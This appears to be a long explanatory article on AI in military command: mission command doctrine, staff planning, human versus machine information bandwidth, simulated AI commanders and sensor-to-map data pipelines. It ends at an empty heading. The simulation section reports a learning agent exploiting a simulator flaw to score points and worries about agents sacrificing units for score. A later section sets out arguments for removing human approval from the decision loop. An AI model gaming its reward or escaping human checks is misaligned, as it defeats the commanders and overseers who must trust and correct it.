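# AI-enabled military command, human-machine teaming and the claim of machine bandwidth

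## Command, mission command and how a staff plans

AI-enabled military command is the use of artificial intelligence to help commanders and their staffs understand a battle, plan what to do next and issue orders. The software sorts reports and sensor data, drafts plans, tests them against a simulated enemy and writes up the result. Most armies that adopt it describe this as human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems each do part of a task and respond to one another. The usual argument for using AI this way concerns bandwidth, the amount of information a person or machine can take in, process or send out in a given time. A modern headquarters receives more information than its people can read, and a machine can read far more.

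The US Army and instructors at its Command and General Staff College, a school for mid-career officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, go further and argue that such tools strengthen mission command. Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to decide how. Others fear that the tools will weaken this practice. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what commanders and staffs do, and how much of their work is handling information.

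### Command and control

Command and control, or C2, is the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's main manual on the subject, distinguishes command from control. Command is the authority an officer lawfully holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. It belongs to a person, never to a headquarters, and a commander who delegates authority still answers for what the unit does. Control is the regulation of forces in line with the commander's intent. Staff officers do much of the daily work of control, which consists of directing units and collecting, processing, displaying and passing on their reports.

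Officers often speak of the "art of command" and the "science of control". The 2019 manual no longer defines either term but keeps the idea behind them. Command is more art than science because it calls for judgement and, in the Army's words, "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Control is closer to science because a staff can measure much of what it deals with, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns and how long a task takes to start and finish. But control also takes some judgement about what subordinates can manage and what is likely to go wrong. The distinction still suggests, as a first guess, that software is better suited to control than to command.

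Older texts use these terms differently. Jensen and Kwon's *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) traces the change to a 2012 white paper by General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which set off years of revision and debate. In that period the Army dropped "command and control" and used "mission command" for a philosophy, a group of staff tasks, and a system of people and networks. The 2019 edition of the doctrine restored "command and control", and Stenson and Crisco's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (2019) presented that edition as a response to lessons learned since 2012. It still appears to be the latest edition. The office behind it, the Mission Command Center of Excellence, closed on June 30, 2026, and its responsibilities passed to Combined Arms Command, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms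 Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026).

### Mission command and its seven principles

Mission command is the U.S. Army's approach to C2. Commanders let subordinates decide and act for themselves as far as the situation allows, and the commander's intent keeps their decisions directed at the same goal. The intent is a statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Commanders write it personally. The Army wants soldiers two levels below them to be able to remember it, so an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

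The seven principles of mission command are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Competence, trust and shared understanding take a unit months of training to build. A mission order states the result to attain and leaves the method to the subordinate. Under disciplined initiative, a subordinate follows the plan until it no longer fits, then has both the freedom and the duty to act within the commander's intent, reporting when able. Risk acceptance means commanders let subordinates take chances and support them when they make honest mistakes, because a lieutenant who expects punishment for a wrong guess will wait for instructions.

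The practice developed when orders travelled slowly. Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (the Army's manual gives 1809) set off decades of reform, and Helmuth von Moltke, who took over the Prussian general staff in 1857, had to direct large forces spread over wide areas. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), an Army Research Laboratory paper, describes armies that had outgrown their means of communication. Moltke issued only essential orders and trained officers so alike that each could predict what the others would do without a message. He also thought that no plan held with any certainty past the first clash with the enemy's main force, because every large engagement created a new situation. The Germans called the method *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The US Army followed the same reasoning in its 1905 field regulations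 and told officers to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change while an order was on its way.

Radio shortened the delay, but the Army has a second reason for delegating. It holds that no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with them all, and that the leader on the spot often understands more than headquarters does. This is a claim about how much information a person can handle, so AI bears on it directly.

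Major General J. Lawton Collins used this method in March 1945, when his VII Corps was driving to meet the US Ninth Army at Paderborn and surround the German forces in the Ruhr. Resistance stiffened short of the town, and the commander of his leading division was killed in action. Collins knew that his superiors wanted the encirclement more than they wanted Paderborn, so he suggested to the Ninth Army's commander that they link up at the village of Lippstadt instead. The two forces met there on 1 April and trapped nearly 350,000 soldiers. Collins ran his own corps the same way, issuing only about two written field orders a month throughout the European campaign.

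Mission command allows tight control when an operation needs it. The Army expects commanders to closely control an air assault or a river crossing under fire, because many units must act in close sequence. In a pursuit, commanders leave many more decisions to subordinates.

### The seven steps of the planning process

A commander with a staff plans through the military decision-making process, or MDMP. The staff works in sections such as intelligence, operations, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons) and sustainment (supply, transport and repair). They develop several courses of action, or COAs, which are candidate plans for the mission, and the commander picks one. During planning, they also send out warning orders, short notices that let subordinate units start preparing before the plan is complete. The MDMP has seven steps, which also appeared on the cover of an earlier U.S. Army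 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*.

| Step | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | A new mission, or the expectation of one | The commander gives first guidance; the chief of staff draws up a timetable; the staff gathers orders, maps and current figures | Initial guidance, planning timetable, warning order |
| 2. Mission analysis | The higher headquarters' order, intelligence reports, available troops and supplies | The whole staff, while the commander makes a separate analysis | Mission statement, commander's intent, planning guidance, criteria for judging COAs, warning order |
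| 3. COA development | Mission statement, intent and guidance | Planners, with help from the other sections | Several COAs, each with a sketch and a written statement |
| 4. COA analysis (wargaming) | The COAs and the enemy's likely plans | Planners and specialists, usually with an intelligence officer playing the enemy | Corrected COAs and a timetable of who does what |
| 5. COA comparison | Wargame results and the criteria from step 2 | The staff | A recommended COA |
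| 6. COA approval | The recommendation | The commander | A decision, final guidance, warning order |
| 7. Orders production | The approved COA | The staff writes; the commander approves | The operation order |

Mission analysis takes the most work of the early steps. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) divides it into 18 tasks. The staff identifies every stated or implied task in the order from higher headquarters, studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian population, separates facts from assumptions, and lists what the commander most needs to find out. Each later step builds on these results, so a mistake here carries into the rest of the planning.

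The staff tests a course of action (COA) by wargaming it in turns of friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction. It records the outcome on a synchronization matrix, a grid that plots units and functions against time. The matrix might show that the artillery will run short of shells on the second day, or that two brigades need the same road at the same time.

*Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes how a division, a formation of more than ten thousand soldiers, plans in large-scale combat operations (LSCO). The division's plans cell has nine authorised posts, none of them for a specialist in protection or C2. Harrell reckons that the cell, with its posts filled, should complete the whole planning process in about two days. Planning continues after the first order. One cell runs the current fight, a second refines the plan for the next, and the plans cell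 works on what comes after that. The plans cell sets out the plan day by day, and the second cell breaks it down into blocks of two or four hours.

In the exercises Harrell describes, however, trainers typically see a division go straight from developing a COA to choosing targets, without a wargame. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in 2015 that units short of time leave out steps, and that most trainers think this often harms the mission. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that the Army's training centres consistently find that staffs do better when they have practised the process beforehand.

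The longer a higher headquarters plans, the less time its subordinates generally have. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, an extract from a commercial guide to doctrine, describes this as the main disadvantage of the process. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use one third of the available time and leave two thirds to the units below. A battalion that receives its order late has little chance to work out its own method, whatever freedom the order grants.

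### Where the hours go

Staff spend a good part of their time moving information around. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe planners who collect and filter data by hand, reformat spreadsheets and documents, and reconcile figures from systems that do not share data. Every transfer adds delay and a chance of error, and briefing slides go out of date during the battle. Matei and Reed do not count the hours this work takes, so how much time could be saved is unclear.

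Such work arises at several steps. At receipt of mission, each section updates its running estimate, a standing record of matters such as ammunition, casualties or serviceable vehicles. During mission analysis, the staff copy tasks out of a long order and check them against the troops and supplies available. After the wargame, someone has to turn the discussion into a matrix, and later into an order with its annexes and map overlays. Staffs also lose information in handovers between cells. Harrell reports that these handovers often amount to files left in a shared folder, and recommends a face-to-face briefing over a map.

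Some of this apparent waste may be useful. McDowell and colleagues propose that repetition, group discussion and restating ideas in different forms became part of staff work because they help tired people under stress to understand a situation and trust one another. They think efforts to introduce new technology often aim to replace these habits. A tool that drafts the order in a minute saves typing, but it may also remove the step in which the supply officer came to understand the plan.

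### The OODA loop and decision support

Arguments for faster staff work often draw on the OODA loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd described. A commander observes what is happening, orients by making sense of it, decides, and acts, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again. If one side completes the cycle faster, its opponent keeps responding to circumstances that no longer hold. Matei and Reed cite a Defense Department strategy that calls for speeding up the commander's loop relative to the adversary's. Boyd put most weight on orientation, which depends on experience and training as much as on data. Collecting data faster speeds up observation, but it speeds up the decision only if someone can interpret the data.

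Software for this purpose is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision that a human then makes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The stakes can be equally high with either. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve is decision support even when approval leads to a strike within minutes.

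### Language models and the terms around them

Most recent proposals for the headquarters involve a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, plans or code in response to instructions. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An operation order with all its annexes may fill much of this window. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around the limit by fetching the relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. An AI agent is software built on an LLM that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools. For example, it might query a supply database, run a simulation and then revise a plan.

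Language models sometimes invent facts or confuse their sources. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* describes how an AI tool based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual. The person writing the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. Retrieval alone does not prevent such errors, since a program can fetch the wrong edition.

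### Command-post AI before language models

The Army had tried to put AI into command posts long before these models existed. Thom Hawkins, from the office that manages its mission command software, and Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, wrote in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that more than thirty years of American efforts had met with relatively little success. In the mid-1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, worked on a computerised assistant for training battle staffs. Later that decade an Army laboratory experimented with CADET, which turned a sketch of a COA into a synchronization matrix. The Command Post of the Future programme explored AI features but ended up without them. The PAL programme led to Apple's Siri but had no direct effect on command posts. The Automated Planning Framework, a set of MDMP tools inside the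 Army's standard command-post software, followed in the 2010s.

Hawkins and Kott give several reasons for the poor record. The Army's tools mostly gathered and displayed information, which saved some labour but made little use of the computing power available. Schools and manuals kept teaching the manual method, so soldiers used it in the field. A decision aid that needs a network connection is also less dependable than a paper map when the connection may fail. Systems built on hand-written rules were expensive to maintain and coped badly with situations their authors had not foreseen. Much of the necessary data, such as the fuel in each vehicle, did not exist in electronic form, and nobody had turned doctrine into rules that a program could apply. A language model eases this last difficulty because it can work from the manuals as they stand, but it cannot restore a lost connection or supply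 fuel data that was never transmitted.

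## The claim that machines have more bandwidth than commanders

The Army's earlier command-post tools failed largely because the software could do too little. Much current writing on command predicts the opposite problem, that the software will work so fast that the commander slows it down.

The military historian James Lacey makes the strongest version of this argument. In *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he predicts that after 2030 AI will control at least the decisive early engagements of a war, and that any military that keeps humans "in the loop", approving each action, or "on the loop", watching and able to step in, will lose. His forecast depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. He sees a sign of what is coming in the Maven Smart System, US military software that fuses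 sensor data and helps to find and manage targets. By his account, Maven made targeting five times faster, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude brought a further tenfold gain. He credits these gains with making possible more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days.

James Giordano and Elise Annett put the point in terms of time. In *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), which Kunal Chauhan posted on the Army's Mad Scientist blog, they describe "cognitive compression", in which the interval between sensing and acting shrinks until people can hardly intervene in a meaningful way. An adversary with AI might then set a pace that purely human-directed forces could not match. Elsa Kania's earlier report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) describes thinkers in the People's Liberation Army who expect a battlefield "singularity", past which human cognition cannot keep up with the speed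 of combat. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues reject this vision in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (2021), noting that it treats the human as the weak link in C2.

Few people dispute a milder version of the claim. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders want help most at the operational level, where they run campaigns and must combine a lot of information quickly.

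The full argument is that war produces more information than people can process, machines can process it faster, the side that decides faster gains an advantage, and so the side that hands more of the work to machines should win. "Bandwidth" here covers four quantities: how much information comes in, how many things get attention at once, how fast orders go out, and how long a decision takes after a report arrives. A machine can be far ahead of a commander on one of these and no better on another.

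### Measuring information in bits

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the enemy could come by any of eight equally likely roads, a reliable report naming the road carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the commander was already 90% sure of the road, a report confirming it carries only about 0.15 bits.

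Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, defined the average uncertainty of a message X as

U(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible message. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives his rate of transmission as

R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t

Here Y is what the receiver gets, U(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after receiving it, and t is the time taken. The capacity of a channel is the highest value R can reach. The formula does not measure truth or importance, so a report of a decoy convoy can carry as many bits as a report of a real one.

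### What a person can handle

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their standard example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The estimate excludes how hard the typist strikes the keys, because that does not change the text.

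Other tasks give figures of the same order. Playing Tetris at the highest level comes to about 7 bits per second, listening to English about 13, reading 28 to 45, and briefly recognising objects 30 to 50. Zheng and Meister consider many of these estimates accurate only to within a factor of two. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap they want to explain. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than ends up in behaviour.

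The estimate may not apply to unconscious processes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). A commander who can tell from a subordinate's voice on the radio that an attack is going badly may be relying on unconscious processing.

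*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, because the words need only update what both know. Commander's intent works the same way. An intent of 100 words holds roughly 500 bits by Zheng and Meister's estimate, yet it can guide a brigade for days if its officers have trained together for months. General Collins's output of about two field orders a month was very low in bits, but that does not mean he commanded badly.

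People can attend to less than they can take in. They can keep only a few things in mind while working with them. In 1956 George Miller estimated the limit at about seven "chunks", groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one. Nelson Cowan gathered a wide range of data in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and argued for three to five. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes later experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. Training can therefore fit more into each chunk even if the number of chunks stays the same. An experienced operations officer probably thinks of a river crossing as one thing, while a new lieutenant has to keep track of the engineers, the smoke and the artillery separately.

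A staff comparing three courses of action against four enemy responses has twelve combinations to consider, more than anyone can hold in mind. People also follow only one train of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for this limit is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about."

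For delay, psychologists use the Hick–Hyman law, which W. E. Hick and Ray Hyman worked out in the early 1950s by timing how quickly people responded to one of several signals. In its usual form it reads

RT = a + b log₂ N

where RT is the reaction time, N is the number of equally likely choices, a covers the time for seeing and moving, and b is the time per bit. Zheng and Meister's review puts the rate at about 5 bits per second, or 200 milliseconds per bit. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* cites values of 30 to 40 milliseconds for undemanding tasks. Going from two choices to eight adds two bits, so it costs 0.4 seconds at the slower rate and less than a tenth of a second at the faster one. With enough practice the effect can vanish. Some researchers, *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes, found that well-trained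 people responded equally fast however many choices they had.

Fractions of a second matter to someone deciding whether to shoot down a missile, but they account for almost none of the two days that Harrell allows a division's planners. The planners spend that time reading, arguing, calculating and waiting for one another.

### Tokens are not bits

Language models process text far faster than people read it. Google announced in February 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could accept up to a million tokens at once, or about four million characters of English at the usual estimate of four characters per token. A person reading at Zheng and Meister's rates would need 25 to 40 hours without a break to read that much. A model's speed varies with its size and the hardware, but at an assumed 5,000 tokens a second it would finish in 200 seconds, roughly 450 to 700 times faster.

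It is fairer to compare the model with a commander's whole staff. A hundred people could divide up the same text and read it in 15 to 24 minutes, but each would know only a hundredth of it and would have to learn the rest from the others at the speed of conversation. So part of the model's advantage over a staff is that it has the whole text in one place.

| Quantity | People | Language model | Why the figures are hard to compare |
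|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 28–45 bits/s reading, about 13 listening | 5,000 tokens/s (assumed) | Accepting text does not guarantee using it |
| Things attended to at once | Three to five chunks | Up to a million tokens | A chunk can stand for a whole brigade, a token for part of a word |
| Output | About 10 bits/s typing | 100 tokens/s (assumed) | A longer order is not a better one |
| Delay | 0.03–0.2 s per bit for simple choices; about two days for a division plan | 200 s to read a million tokens, plus writing time | Someone still has to check and approve the result |

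Bits and tokens also measure different things. Tokens count all text, however repetitive or irrelevant, whereas Zheng and Meister's bits count only the choices that affect a task. In their example from machine vision, the image-recognition network AlexNet sorted photographs of about 1.2 million bits each into 1,000 categories, and naming one category in a thousand takes 10 bits. Its rate could therefore be given as 1.2 million bits per image or as 10, depending on whether one measures the input or the output. Dividing a model's tokens per second by a commander's bits per second gives a number with no clear meaning. A proper test would give a staff and a machine the same reports and questions, then compare their speed and accuracy.

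### When more information makes decisions worse

Taking in information faster helps only if it improves the decision. In a 2004 review of research on information overload, Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis described the relation between information and decision quality as an inverted U. People decide better as they receive more information, up to a point. Beyond that point they stop using new information in the decision, lose track of what matters and decide worse. The studies came from fields such as accounting, marketing and organisation science, so they do not show where that point lies for a brigade staff. It presumably depends on the time available, the staff's experience and how much of the material is relevant.

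Shackelford and Lilly (2026), both Army officers, make a similar observation in *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*. They write that command posts are already saturated with information, and that unfiltered AI recommendations could overwhelm the people who have to decide, a result they call "paralysis by analysis". They draw on professional experience, and few measurements exist. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the true effect of generative AI on human thinking and decision-making as unexplored, although the Army has experimented with it in planning for several years.

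Supporters of AI reasonably reply that the machine should do the reading so that the commander does not have to. Matei and Reed propose that AI condense field data as it moves up the chain of command and distil guidance as it moves down. An overloaded commander would then receive less information and might decide better. But the commander cannot easily tell what the summary left out. If software reduces 1,000 reports of 500 characters each to half a page, checking it against the originals takes one person three to five hours. In practice the staff will sample a few reports or trust the summary, so the software will determine what the commander sees.

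### Two calculations

Suppose a staff needs ten hours to produce an order, and software can speed up eight of them. The other two are spent on work such as the commander's own thinking and approval. Multiplying Lacey's fivefold and tenfold gains in targeting gives a 50-fold speedup. If the software achieved that on its share, the eight hours would shrink to 0.16 and the whole cycle would take 2.16 hours, making it only 4.6 times faster.

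Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the overall gain is

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If software can speed up 80% of a ten-hour command cycle (p = 0.8), even an infinitely fast machine makes the whole cycle at most five times faster. Making the software 100 times faster instead of 50 shortens the cycle only from 2.16 hours to 2.08. Keeping the software at 50 times and cutting the human part from two hours to one shortens it to 1.16 hours, an overall gain of 8.6 times. Once the software is fast, human work takes up nearly all the remaining time, which is why those who care most about speed want to remove people from the cycle. Whether they should depends on what people contribute in those two hours.

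The time saved is still valuable because it can go to subordinate units. If 30 hours remain before an attack, the Army's one-third rule gives headquarters 10 and subordinate units 20. A headquarters that finishes in 2.16 hours leaves them nearly 28, provided that it does not use the extra time for further refinements.

If software issues 60 recommendations an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the officer can check 12 an hour and the other 48 go unchecked. Over an eight-hour shift, the backlog reaches 384. The headquarters can assign five officers to the job, shorten each check to a minute, have the software issue fewer recommendations, or check only a sample.

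Sampling can miss serious errors. If three of the 60 recommendations contain a serious error, and the officer checks 12 at random and catches every error in those, the chance that all three errors escape is (48 × 47 × 46) / (60 × 59 × 58), or about one half. An officer who checks the risky recommendations instead will do better, but needs some way to identify them.

Real rates vary widely. Lacey cites 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. At that rate, two officers on duty around the clock could give each strike a five-minute check, though that may not be long enough. Lacey also repeats a report that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying people to target in Gaza, produced names so quickly that commanders had 20 seconds for each. In 20 seconds a person can read 560 to 900 characters, or about a paragraph. That is enough time to read the machine's recommendation,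 but it leaves very little for examining the evidence behind it. People also check less carefully when the machine is usually right, which makes the problem worse.

### Artificial commanders trained in a game

Having machines and commanders fight the same battle is a more direct way to compare them. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test at the Army Research Laboratory, using a brigade-sized attack called TigerClaw. The researchers built the first version in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, by giving its science-fiction units Army map symbols and roughly realistic speeds and weapon ranges. The Blue force had to cross a wadi, a desert watercourse with few crossing points, then defeat the Red force and take certain ground.

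Their artificial commander learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more points. It gained 10 points when Blue units crossed the wadi or destroyed a Red unit, and lost 10 when they retreated across it or when Red destroyed a Blue unit. It trained in 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent, and the researchers then ran it through 100 test battles. They compared it with a program that acted at random and with one human player, who fought ten battles. The artificial commander scored slightly better than the human and lost fewer units. The paper concludes that such agents can "outperform significantly" human and doctrine-based baselines, but a slight lead over one player in ten battles is weak evidence that they can significantly outperform humans.

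The comparison with doctrine is stronger. Goecks and colleagues rebuilt TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning simulator that connects to the Army's command-post software, and compared a learning program with rules that military experts had written from doctrine. The program practised on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, using 39 parallel processes. Over 100 test battles, it cut average Blue losses from about 4 units under the rules to 0.4, and raised Red losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It fought with its most lethal units, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept vulnerable units out of contact.

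This result is impressive, but the winner had very little bandwidth, in the sense of how much information it took in. It worked from a list of 17 features, such as position, fuel, ammunition and perceived enemies, and chose among 12 actions, so each choice carried at most 3.6 bits. Its advantage was the practice it got from 212,000 battles. OpSim's designers estimate that 30 runs of TigerClaw would take 240 hours in real time, or eight hours each, and at that length 212,000 battles would last more than 190 years. The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting machines rehearse a plan many times than for letting them read more reports.

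The game also left out much of what makes command hard. Blue units in StarCraft II did not fight, even to defend themselves, unless the player or program ordered it, so there were no subordinates to use initiative or misunderstand an order. The Red force followed a script or the game's own routine, so no human opponent was trying to mislead anyone. Both programs learned and fought on the same scenario, and Goecks and colleagues call it an open question how varied the training must be before a program can cope with a real battlefield. In an early run, one program exploited a flaw in the simulator to drive armour across terrain that should have been impassable. The researchers worried that such a program would sacrifice units for a higher final score in ways that a human commander might refuse.

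Walsh and colleagues compared ten games with ten command and control (C2) processes. They concluded that real tasks differ greatly from games, mainly because games have fixed rules, which AI regularly exploits. A current system would probably score higher than the small programs of 2021, but a higher score in the same game would be little evidence of how well it could handle real C2 tasks.

### Poor data, jammed radios and deception

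The argument that more bandwidth leads to better command assumes that the information is worth processing. Shackelford and Lilly trace bad data to the supply specialist who types in each vehicle's mileage and hours. If a third of these records are out of date, a faster machine produces the wrong total sooner. Shackelford and Lilly accept that AI can forecast breakdowns and spot weak points in a supply chain. They also report that the 4th Infantry Division saved time finding and striking targets with Next Generation C2, the Army's programme to put headquarters software on shared data. Software can also compare records and flag discrepancies.

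The slowest link also limits how quickly information can travel. Suppose jamming leaves a unit with a radio link of 2,400 bits per second. A one-megabyte photograph then takes almost an hour to send, while a 150-character order takes half a second. The speed of the computer at either end hardly matters. Moltke's short orders were an earlier response to the same limit. Supporters can answer that units could run smaller models on their own machines, and that Matei and Reed's condensation would help most on a link like this, because the forward unit would send a two-line summary instead of the picture. Headquarters would then be unable to look at the original.

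Speed is less useful against deception. If an enemy puts out ten inflatable tanks and three sensors detect each one, they produce 30 false reports, and a system that treats agreement among sensors as confirmation will become more confident that the tanks are real. A Brookings paper (2020) that separates prediction from judgement argues that once AI becomes good at predicting the answer to a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. It concludes that relying more on AI makes the human element in war more important. Giordano and Annett point out that a machine may still notice patterns that analysts miss. Ten tanks that leave no tracks and burn no fuel might be such a pattern, but the machine could detect it only if someone had collected data on tracks and fuel and the enemy had not thought to fake them too.

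The two sides disagree most deeply about judgement. In Boyd's theory, the faster side wins only if all else is equal, and Simpson and colleagues argue that it would not be. A headquarters built for speed alone may fail to recognise a situation it has never met and keep rapidly recommending actions, which they call a "fragility trap". Commanders must also decide whether fighting is a proportionate response at all, and Simpson and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn such judgement into measures a program could follow. Their argument is theoretical and has no experimental support. They propose exposing the system to small, deliberate shocks so that people and software learn from failures they can survive.

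Lacey answers that AGI would match or exceed people at judgement too, so a human would have no such weakness to make up for. He still wants officers to study war as deeply as they can, since they would have to give the machine its intent before the fighting started. If he is right about AGI, the case for handing over the battle rests on how well machines judge, and their reading speed adds little to it. If he is wrong, a force that removes its commanders to save the last two hours of planning loses the people most likely to recognise inflatable tanks as decoys.

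## How AI turns battlefield data into a commander's picture

Commanders can recognise a decoy only if signs that it is one reach them. Software now does much of the sorting between the sensor and the headquarters. It finds objects in images, labels them, combines them with other reports, stores and ranks the results, summarises them and draws them on a map. A mistake at any step can show the commander false information or hide true information.

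### One drone image, from sensor to screen

In this example, a drone films eight vehicles in a valley, partly under trees. The numbers are invented, but most systems of this kind follow these steps.

The software first scans video frames and draws boxes around possible vehicles, giving each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the score above which a box counts as a detection. If the software cuts the day's images into 10,000 small squares and 100 of them contain a vehicle, a detector that finds 90% of the vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of the empty squares will report 288 detections, of which 198 are false. A stricter setting might find 70% of the vehicles, with false alarms on only 0.2% of the empty squares. The staff would see about 90 detections, 70 of them real, but would miss 30 vehicles. The better setting depends on whether missing a tank or wasting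 an hour does more harm, and an engineer may have chosen the setting in use months before the battle.

Labelling assigns each box a category. The software might score one vehicle 0.55 as a tank, 0.40 as a recovery vehicle (which tows broken-down tanks) and 0.05 as a truck. If it passes on only the top label, the next program receives "tank" with no sign of the uncertainty. Snow, mud, netting and vehicle types absent from the training images make a wrong label more likely. A person can check the label by opening the image. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, contrasts this with a prediction of the enemy's next move, which nobody can check by looking it up.

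Fusion combines the labelled image with other sources, perhaps a radio intercept and a call from a patrol. The software must first decide whether they all concern the same vehicles. If it gets this wrong, eight vehicles become sixteen, or two enemy companies merge into one. It must then work out how sure to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂

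where each L is how many times likelier that report is if tanks are there than if they are not. With a 20% chance of tanks at the start (odds of 1 to 4) and two reports with L = 3, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. The calculation assumes that the reports are independent. If the second is only a copy of the first that arrived through another headquarters, it adds nothing, and the right answer is 43%. Sensors fooled by the same decoy are not independent either.

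The software stores the result as a record with a position, a time, a source and a label. The position becomes less reliable with time. After half an hour, vehicles that can average 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of the recorded position, an area of 314 square kilometres, but that position still looks just as exact.

Ranking uses the commander's priorities to reduce thousands of such records to a short list. It can drop anomalies, because something that resembles no known threat tends to score low. Pfaff describes an imaginary case in which armoured vehicles are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. A model flags the pattern as unusual. The soldiers suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences or a command post, and they set the model to search for radio signals and supply traffic that would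 fit either explanation. The case goes well because the model detects unusual patterns, whereas one that scored only resemblance to known formations would have ranked the vehicles near the bottom of the list.

The last two steps are summary and display. A language model or a template turns the short list into a few sentences, and may omit a qualifier such as "possibly". The display then places a symbol on the common operational picture, the shared map that each headquarters tailors to its own needs. A tank symbol based on one doubtful image can look the same as one based on six good reports.

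Small error rates add up along the chain. If each of the seven steps handles an item correctly 95% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of items reach the commander intact. Real systems may do better, since fusion can correct a bad label and an analyst can catch an odd result. But an enemy also tries to cause errors, with decoys for the cameras, fake radio traffic for the fusion software and, if hackers can get in, changes to the stored records.

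### Condensation and distillation

Matei and Reed divide this chain into two parts. Condensation turns large amounts of raw data into structured records that software can search. Distillation selects from those records what a particular commander needs.

They recommend two kinds of database for condensation. A graph database stores things and the links between them. For example, the eight vehicles might be linked to a fuel truck, the truck to a depot, and the depot to an enemy brigade. An analyst can ask what else connects to that depot, which may expose a hidden supply network. A vector database turns each text or image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and places items with similar meanings close together. A search for "fuel convoy" can find a report of "tanker lorries heading south" even though the two share no words.

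One wrong link in a graph, such as a truck assigned to the wrong brigade, distorts the results of every search that passes through it. Embeddings capture a sentence's topic better than what it asserts, so "the bridge is intact" and "the bridge is not intact" may have very similar embeddings.

Distillation begins with the commander's critical information requirements, the few questions whose answers would most affect the next decision. Matei and Reed describe a French-designed process, the Augmented Near real-Time Instrument for Critical Information Processing and Evaluation, which starts with three to five such questions and breaks each into parts. Simple rules handle the easy parts and raise an alert for events such as damage to a bridge appearing in an image. People and software work together on harder parts, such as whether the enemy is changing its posture. All the alerts go to one screen,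 where the staff check them and adjust the thresholds. In Matei and Reed's example, a battalion commander who would otherwise get 40 updates about collapsed bridges receives one message reporting that the main supply route is out and recommending another within four hours.

### The case for telling people different things

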